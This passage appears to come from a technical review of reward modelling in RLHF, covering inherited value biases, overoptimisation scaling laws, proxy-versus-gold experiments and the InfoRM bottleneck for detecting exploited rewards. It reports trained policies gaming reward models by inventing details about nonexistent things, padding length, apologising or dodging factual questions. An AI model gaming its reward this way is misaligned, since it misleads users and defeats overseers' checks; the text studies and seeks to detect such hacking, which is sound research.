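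The controlled runs tracked only two value dimensions. The researchers respond that the public models also differed by base model on the moral themes, and that correcting many dimensions at once might take still more data. They didn't compare the models' agency and communion rankings with people's, so "bias" here means a difference between models, and neither family is known to be closer to human opinion.

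### Values that arrive before the preferences

The closest independent evidence for inheritance comes from language models rather than reward models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. The fine-tuned models' bias patterns grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other researchers.

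In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' values changed during preference training. In their test, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake, rated it from one to five stars, and must choose what to tell the friend. A mathematical model of polite speech converts the choices into weights on being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each of two preference datasets, using DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The datasets moved them in the expected directions, but Qwen stayed more informative than Llama throughout.

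The one exception was that, under reinforcement learning, the balance between informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project converged to about 0.7 in all four runs, where 1 is fully informative. All four used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain the agreement. In the reward-model study, Qwen-based reward models strongly favoured words about relationships, yet the Qwen language model gave kindness slightly less weight than Llama did. The models and tests differ, but the values attributed to Qwen depend on how researchers measure them.

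Some evidence suggests that the decisive influence comes after pretraining, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after fine-tuning on real chat logs, but by 0.01 after fine-tuning on a synthetic instruction dataset. Standard preference training then changed the models' stances much less than fine-tuning had. In the preference datasets used, the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style and took nearly the same positions.

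To check this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting response was preferred, DPO raised the same model's support for immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning against a reward model changed that support by at most 0.02, whichever response was preferred. They attribute the small change to the KL penalty, so this result doesn't show what the reward model had learned.

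*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives a clearer case of a bias that came only partly from pretraining. Pretrained models rarely gave up a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a suggested wrong answer, but the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained network already contained a weak form of the relevant feature, which later training amplified three- to fivefold.

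Christian and colleagues started their reward models from instruction-tuned networks, so we can't tell from their runs how much of the gap came from pretraining and how much from instruction tuning. This matters for correcting a bias at its source, but less for the judgment target, because both stages come before the reward model is trained on comparisons.

### How the starting network fills in the rest

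Nobody has yet traced the mechanism inside a reward model, but the final layer's weighted sum of activations suggests one. Suppose two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, both learn from human judgments to reward the same direction in those activations, which marks a fitting answer. If Gemma's pretraining placed "love" further along that direction than "freedom", and Llama's did the reverse, the two models will rank the words in opposite orders. Both could fit every training comparison equally well. When the comparisons don't test a distinction like this one, the ranking comes from pretraining, and minimizing the loss doesn't require changing it.

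An unjudged distinction works slightly differently, because raters may see it without reacting to it. If they split evenly between two responses, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward gap $d$ is zero. But for small gaps the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{d}) \approx \log 2 + \frac{d^2}{8}.$$

A reward model that starts with a gap of 0.5 between two responses' scores predicts that 62% of raters will choose the higher-scoring one. This adds only about 0.03 to the loss per pair, so a modest number of comparisons may barely reduce a gap of that size inherited from pretraining.

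Where human judgments leave a question open, a reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining, which isn't always worse than the judgments. A language model that learned pharmacology from its pretraining text might score the correct dose above the dangerous one even if no rater could tell them apart. Training on more comparisons from the same raters would then gradually erase that useful distinction. In value translation, two agents that start from different world models could learn from identical judgments and still end up with different values on every question the judgments leave open.

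Judgments that consistently address a value can quickly override the starting network's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), 1,000 pairs from a single field were enough to make a reward model built on Llama 3.1 prefer harmful advice. The version trained on financial advice chose the harmful answer in 95.5% of 799 test pairs, and in 94.9% of those from other fields. The original language model had favoured the harmful answer in only 24.8%. The judgments covered only finance, so the preference presumably spread to law and home safety through similarities between kinds of advice that the network had already learned. It didn't spread equally well from every training field. The version trained on medical advice chose the harmful answer in 97% of legal cases but only 55% of those about relationships.

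## Optimising against a reward model to see which lost distinctions matter

A wrong score does no harm if the policy never writes the response that gets it. But optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Optimising against a reward model therefore shows which of its errors and omissions affect behaviour, including errors on responses that ordinary held-out comparisons barely cover.

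Suppose a policy answers a medical question in one of three ways:

| Answer | Share of the starting policy's answers | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| Fluent but wrong | 1% | −2 | 2 |

The reward model ranks unhelpful and good answers correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs include one fluent wrong answer, so the model would look accurate on held-out comparisons, and its rewards have a correlation of 0.72 with true quality. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so weakening the penalty (raising $1/\beta$) has the following effect:

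| $1/\beta$ | Share of fluent wrong answers | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.28 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 58% | 1.56 | −0.74 |

The average reward rises in every row, while quality improves a little and then falls well below its starting level. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, makes the same general point that a reward model with low prediction error can still produce a poor policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also models training on human feedback as an exponential reweighting. This reweighting improves quality when the learned reward agrees with true quality, but can amplify the reward's errors when it doesn't.

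### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally built for InstructGPT, in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and they kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.

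They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward throughout. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average reward was zero.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000. The square root is a natural unit because, if rewards are roughly normally distributed, the best of $n$ responses scores about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The proxy reward therefore grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The gold reward followed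 two different formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each set of runs, with different values for the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly the improvement fades. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope $1 - 0.5d$ reaches zero at $d = 2$, where the gold reward peaks at $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The gold reward returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million responses.

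The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, where the gold reward is about 1.36.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curve shapes and did not derive them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. They tested the best-of-$n$ formula more strictly, choosing it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then predicting the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The predictions matched.

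The two methods are hard to compare by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point to get the same change in gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

### Noise and extrapolation

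Part of the gap between the two rewards comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Selecting a response with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error, and the expected gold gain is only a fixed share of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

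If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. This kind of error wastes optimisation effort but never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so this noise can't be the whole explanation.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, the longer answer may have been better in every comparison the raters made, so the proxy learns that longer is better without limit. On this reading, noise lowers $\alpha$ and extrapolation produces $\beta$. Length beyond the range of the training data is an untested distinction, which does little damage until optimisation makes very long answers common.

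With larger proxies, the gold reward started to fall only after more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every proxy size, while $\beta$ decreased smoothly with more parameters. For best-of-$n$ sampling, halving $\beta$ while $\alpha$ stays the same would double both the distance to the peak and its height. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about as large. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

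More training data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A single pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but four passes over the same comparisons didn't. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant, and the developer sees $M$ comparisons before learning which prompt will come up. If the policy can move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, its average gain in gold reward is at most

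$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

So the amount of data eventually limits the gains, and a policy shouldn't move much further than about $\log(pM)$. Extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on $M$, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With clean labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. A line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger ones.

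The optimisation rule also affects the peak. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the learned rewards as uncertain within a chosen range. One cautious rule maximises the worst-case reward within that range, much like taking the minimum of an ensemble. It reached a peak gold reward of only 0.79, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached 1.20 and 1.27, so too much caution can lower the peak more than the errors it prevents. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's own rule minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same rewards. It reached 1.43.

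### Ignored features and wrongly rewarded features

The formula for the best policy shows why a reward model's omissions and its mistakes have different effects. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio never changes, however weak the penalty. Suppose a policy gives the correct dose of a medicine four times as often as a dangerous one, and the reward model can't tell the answers apart. After optimisation, the policy still gives the correct dose four times as often.

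Now suppose the reward model scores the dangerous answer 0.10 higher than the correct one, which corresponds to raters choosing it 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and the odds of a correct dose fall from 4 to about 0.54. The policy now gives the dangerous dose 65% of the time, up from 20%, because of a small preference that might reflect only slightly smoother wording.

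An ignored feature can still change if it tends to occur with a rewarded one. If the dangerous answers happen to be more fluent and the reward model favours fluency, their share rises. But omission alone is not enough to cause overoptimization. Put all the responses that get the same score into a group $g$, and suppose that the score $r(g)$ equals the group's true average quality $q$ under the starting policy. Optimisation moves probability between groups without changing the mix inside them, so for any resulting policy $\pi$

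$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] = \sum_g \pi(g)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q \mid g] = \sum_g \pi(g)\,r(g) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

True quality then rises exactly as fast as the reward. The policy doesn't learn to improve on the ignored feature, but it doesn't get worse overall. True quality can fall only if some group's score is wrong for the responses the policy now writes.

The result depends on two conditions that real training only approximates. Reinforcement learning changes shared weights, which can change the mix of responses within a group. A group's average quality may also be right for the responses raters saw but wrong for a policy that produces a different mix.

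In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) also separates requirements that an evaluator omits from those it assesses wrongly. He adds that numerical error doesn't always matter. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-$n$ sampling against it never makes responses systematically worse.

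*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had wrongly learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because this raised its reward, and training collapsed.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer test of this difference between ignored and wrongly rewarded features. The researchers used two small language models as policies, one from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2, and built one proxy reward model from each family. With equal training data the Qwen proxy was clearly better, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs to give both proxies the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%.

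The gold reward was the average score from two larger Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The researchers also used it to label the better response in each training pair. They trained each policy against each proxy with three random seeds, giving twelve runs, and used a KL penalty in every run. They measured both rewards in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores to make them comparable.

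Their main measure is the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unmatched share is 40%. By the end of training, this share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues think the Llama policies did worse because they started out weaker, which left less real quality to gain from training.

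The gold reward stopped improving but did not collapse. In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. In that run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Across the main runs, the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw clear declines, but they ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They also found that adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the plateau to the penalty. Their evidence is thin, though, because the decline in their single run with a looser penalty was 0.067, which is within the range of the main runs.

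### What the policies learned to do

The researchers also tested the policies with questions whose answers they knew. In one test, they asked about some 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, so the honest response is to admit being unable to verify the item. In another, they asked 300 ordinary factual questions. Another language model, Gemma 4, classified the responses.

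| Policy | Proxy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither proxy could check facts, and each rewarded something different in place of accuracy. The Qwen proxy gave higher rewards to confident, specific claims. In the starting policies' responses, it scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 below. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost everything and nearly always invented details when they didn't know, up from most of the time before training.

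The Llama proxy gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as lists of resources. Policies trained against it stopped answering questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. They made things up less often, but this is not clear evidence of greater honesty, because the Llama policy left 98% of ordinary questions unanswered.

The researchers attribute the results to the policies learning whatever their proxy rewarded. This explanation fits the Qwen proxy well but the Llama proxy less well. Before training, the Llama proxy gave invented details no advantage over admitted uncertainty in the Qwen policy's answers, and an advantage of up to 0.56 in the Llama policy's. Yet both policies largely stopped inventing details. The comparison may have missed the behaviour that the Llama proxy rewarded most, which was advice on finding the answer elsewhere. The researchers kept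 only the final version of each policy, so the tests can't show how the behaviour developed.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, provides the best test of an ignored feature. The researchers repeated the same factual questions with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Both proxies gave about the same reward whether or not the response followed the suggestion, with differences between −0.21 and 0.18. The gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower for responses that followed it.

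Before training, a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama, counting only responses that committed to the right or the suggested answer. After training, the effect was within 9 points of its starting value in all four combinations of policy and proxy, as the formula predicts for a feature that doesn't affect the proxy's score. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy gave so few definite answers that its figure is very uncertain.

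Style followed the same pattern as fact. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but for at most 4% under the Llama proxy. With the Llama proxy, the Qwen policy's responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens. A simple rule against formatting or length might not help much. When Wang and colleagues added a length penalty, a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's 60% of the time, down from 67% without the penalty.

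We can't attribute the difference in the proxies' behaviour to pretraining alone. These runs used only one proxy from each family, and reward models that differ only in random seed can disagree substantially, so another Qwen proxy might not have rewarded invention as strongly. The researchers also trained the proxies on different amounts of preference data to match their accuracy. Still, the contrast shows that held-out accuracy is a weak guide to what a policy will learn.

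### Policies and proxies from the same family

A policy and a reward model built from the same pretrained network might share blind spots, which would make the reward model easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Qwen, Llama and OLMo model families. Even before any optimisation, proxies favoured responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to the gold reward.

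However, optimisation didn't exploit it. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the unmatched share of the gain differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and mixed pairs. With reinforcement learning, the difference was 0.2 points for policies at a KL divergence of 4, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either side, so a moderate effect is still possible.

One reason to expect little effect is that a bonus applied equally to everything a policy writes works like the constant $C(x)$, which doesn't change the best policy.

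The amount of training data affected the unmatched share far more than the proxy's family did. When the researchers selected the best of 64 responses, the unmatched share fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general explanation of reward hacking called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward model compresses these into one number, so very different responses can get the same score, as in the survey's example of a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that score well and are easy to produce. When developers keep retraining both the evaluator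 and the policy, the two can also adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

The hypothesis describes excess length well. Raters find complex answers hard to judge and often take length as a sign of thoroughness. Length is also much easier to represent in a single score than conciseness or relevance. A policy can lengthen its answers more easily than it can improve them, so its answers get longer during optimisation, as they did even against ensembles of reward models.

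But compression cannot be the whole cause of the decline. As the grouping argument shows, a score that merges responses but gives each group its correct average doesn't cause a decline. Wahi similarly argues that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering a task requires. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen proxy distinguished invented details from honest answers but wrongly scored the invented details higher. Some researchers even compress reward models further to remove spurious features, which suggests that compression isn't the main problem.

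The hypothesis is also too general to predict which behaviours will grow. Both proxies in that experiment compressed responses into one number with the same accuracy, yet one produced invention and the other evasion. We can describe either, after the fact, as a feature that survived compression. The survey also attributes rising sycophancy to raters' tendency to prefer agreement, which reward models inherit. This is plausible for human raters, but it depends on agreement being rewarded. In the experiment, the labels came from a gold reward that penalised agreement with wrong answers, and sycophancy didn't grow.

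Some of the survey's stronger claims are doubtful. It uses the hypothesis to explain why the problem gets worse as models become more capable, but the larger policy that Gao and colleagues tested didn't overoptimise more than the smaller one. It also calls the eventual decline in quality a structural guarantee. But Wahi points to theoretical work on selecting among responses in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours. Adaptation between evaluator and policy may matter in practice, but the main experiments here produced the gap with a fixed reward model.

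An experiment could separate the effects of compression from those of wrong values. Researchers could pick one feature, such as whether a dose is correct, and train three proxies on gold labels. The first would use the labels unchanged. The second would use randomised labels for pairs that differ only in the dose, so that its score ignores the dose. The third would use reversed labels for some of those pairs, so that its score slightly favours the wrong dose. If compression is enough to cause harm, optimising against the second proxy should make doses worse. If wrong values are necessary, doses should get clearly worse only under the third. The three proxies would need equal accuracy on everything else for the comparison to be fair.

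Another test would be to measure what a proxy rewards before training and publish predictions about which behaviours will become more common. Wang, Du and colleagues came close to doing this. Their results suggest that such predictions need to cover responses the starting policy rarely produces.

### What a gold reward leaves out

A gold reward model also predicts human judgments. The one Gao and colleagues used was trained on human comparisons, as was the model that labelled the proxies' training data in most experiments of this kind. The gap between proxy and gold therefore measures only what the proxy lost in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raters may choose a response that only appears to match their intent, as when a robot hand trained on human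 feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The design also largely rules out averaged-out and unjudged distinctions. A single gold reward supplies the labels, so there is no disagreement between raters to average out. Every difference in gold reward also affects the labels, apart from the near-ties that Wang, Du and colleagues discarded, so very little is unjudged. The remaining losses are untested distinctions and those that a small proxy can't learn to recognise, and more data can help with both. The results on data size may therefore look better than they would with human raters. The formula from Aouad and colleagues assumes that comparisons depend on the true reward, so it doesn't cover qualities that raters never notice.

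Adding judges only partly solves this. Wang, Du and colleagues' two gold models agreed on 91% of a set of test pairs, and two judges from another family agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86%. That makes an error specific to one gold model less likely. But all of these judges are language models trained on similar text, so their agreement can't rule out a shared error. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on Skywork's preference data favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did. If the gold models have the same bias, a policy that became vaguer would seem to improve.

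The factual tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the gold reward. The researchers invented the nonexistent laws and novels, and the factual questions have known answers. When the Llama policy was trained against the Llama proxy, its average gold reward on general prompts rose overall, even though its share of correct answers to factual questions fell from 35% to 2%.

New human comparisons of the optimised responses would catch many cases where the proxy had mispredicted the raters, but they would miss a dose that no rater could recognise as dangerous.

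## Compressing a reward model to what predicts judgments

Ideally, a reward model's score is a minimal sufficient statistic for the raters' choices. The hidden layers that produce the score are far from minimal, because they also carry information about length, formatting and much else from pretraining. When the comparisons don't determine which of these features matter, the final layer can put weight on the wrong ones.

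Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *InfoRM* by limiting how much information reaches the final layer. Their method, extended in 2025, is the closest practical attempt at a minimal sufficient statistic for human judgments, so it shows what happens when a developer takes the goal of predicting those judgments almost literally.

### The information bottleneck

The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities $A$ and $B$, it is

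$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The result is in bits, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose either response in a pair is equally likely to be the longer one. If raters always chose the longer response, knowing which was longer would give 1 bit of information about their choice. If they chose the longer response 70% of the time, this would give only 0.12 bits.

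An information bottleneck is a training method that keeps information about a target and penalises other information about the input. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one to simplify reward functions so that people could understand them more easily. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the target and $S$ the compressed representation, the method maximises

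$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S).$$

The first term is the number of bits that $S$ keeps about the target, and the second is the number it keeps about the input. As $\beta$ rises, the method puts features with similar rewards into the same group. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty on a policy.)

In InfoRM, $X$ is the text of the responses, $Y$ is the rater's choice, and the objective is slightly different:

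$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The second term counts only the information about the text that the rater's choice doesn't account for, which Miao and colleagues call irrelevant to human preference. Because the network computes $S$ from the text alone, $I(X;S \mid Y)$ equals $I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, so InfoRM's objective favours the same representations as the ordinary bottleneck with a weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$. "Irrelevant" here therefore means only that the information doesn't help to predict the choice, regardless of what raters care about.

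Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so the researchers train on a bound. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the network maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The loss has two parts, the Bradley-Terry objective and the compression penalty. For each response, the network outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every dimension of $S$, then draws a random value from that normal distribution. A small second network turns the values into a reward. Each dimension adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$ to the penalty, which is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. A dimension with those settings for every response carries no information. For it to carry some, the network must move its mean away from zero or reduce its noise, and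 either change raises the penalty. With $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, for example, the dimension adds 0.82. Training keeps that dimension in use only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices enough to outweigh the added penalty.

### Accuracy and policies

In the 2024 experiments, a larger model supplied the preference labels and the gold reward. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. Policies trained against InfoRM kept improving on the gold reward, while those trained against an ordinary reward model eventually got worse.

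Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with reward models trained on Anthropic's human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They built both kinds of reward model on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The table shows average accuracy across the four language models.

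| Test | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, like the training data | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Harmlessness, like the training data | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| RewardBench | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| RM-Bench | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 49.3% |
| HelpSteer | 59.3% | 61.6% |

On the four less familiar tests, InfoRM was ahead by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points for every language model. The smallest average gain was on RM-Bench, which tests whether style interferes with a reward model's scoring of content. If compression worked mainly by removing stylistic features, the gain there should have been among the largest.

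GPT-4 also compared the responses of policies trained with each reward model. For all four language models, the policy trained with InfoRM won more often than it lost against the one trained with an ordinary reward model. On a set of requests for help, for example, the Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. The advantage was less clear when training with the ordinary reward model included a KL penalty. Against those policies, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policies trained with InfoRM lost slightly more comparisons than they won on both sets of safety prompts.

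### Exploited rewards as outliers

The 2025 version also uses the compressed representation to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify reward-hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, including excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. In InfoRM's compressed space, these responses lay far from those the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close to them. The pattern appeared with all four language models on 15 datasets.

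To measure how far a response $s$ lies from the earlier ones, the researchers use Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the earlier responses' representations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula measures distance relative to this variation. Suppose the earlier responses vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A response one unit from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it differs only in the first direction and 10 if it differs only in the second. Straight-line distance is 1 in both cases, and when the researchers tried it, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily.

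If the earlier representations follow a normal distribution, one can calculate the probability that a response of the same kind would lie at least as far out. The researchers flag responses for which this probability is below 1% and track the share they flag during training. The share stays low until hacking sets in, then rises sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The researchers also subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance, which discourages the policy from producing outliers. For Llama 2, the policy trained with this penalty beat the one trained with InfoRM alone in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16.3%, but the two were nearly even on helpfulness prompts.

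The 1% threshold isn't a strict false-alarm rate because, before the test, the researchers filter the earlier responses to bring them closer to a normal distribution and apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. GPT-4's list covers only known symptoms, so a new kind of exploit would count as normal.

The distance has a more basic limitation as a check on values, because it measures only changes that the compressed representation records. If a policy starts to recommend a dangerous dose that no rater would notice, the compression penalty pushes the network to leave the dose out, and the response may not be an outlier. A harmless change of style could make a response an outlier if raters had reacted to style. Still, outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden space didn't reliably match hacked responses, so compression does seem to improve detection of the symptoms on GPT-4's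 list.

### Which features the penalty removes

Miao and colleagues say that compression filters out spurious features, but a small example shows why this is only partly true. Suppose a representation can keep or drop each of three independent differences between two responses, and either response is equally likely to have the advantage on each. Keeping a difference is worthwhile if the bits it gives about the rater's choice exceed $\beta$ times the bits needed to store it.

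| Difference between the responses | Raters' choice | Bits to store | Bits about the choice | Dropped when $\beta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is better argued (every pair) | 75% choose it | 1 | 0.189 | 0.19 |
| One is longer (every pair) | 70% choose it | 1 | 0.119 | 0.12 |
| One recommends a dangerous dose (1 pair in 100) | 75% choose the other | 0.091 | 0.0019 | 0.02 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the representation keeps length and drops the dangerous dose. Yet when a pair contains a dangerous dose, the dose predicts the raters' choice better than length does. The representation drops it first because it is rare. Storing the dose takes about 9 bits per 100 pairs, and those bits help predict only one choice. Even if every rater rejected the dangerous dose, the threshold $\beta$ above which the representation drops it would rise only to 0.11, still below the threshold for length.

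Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective with unlimited comparisons, a 75% preference for the safe dose produces the same reward gap whether the difference appears in half the pairs or one in a million. With compression, the gap can depend on how common the difference is, and the calculation leaves out the harm that the unsafe dose would cause.

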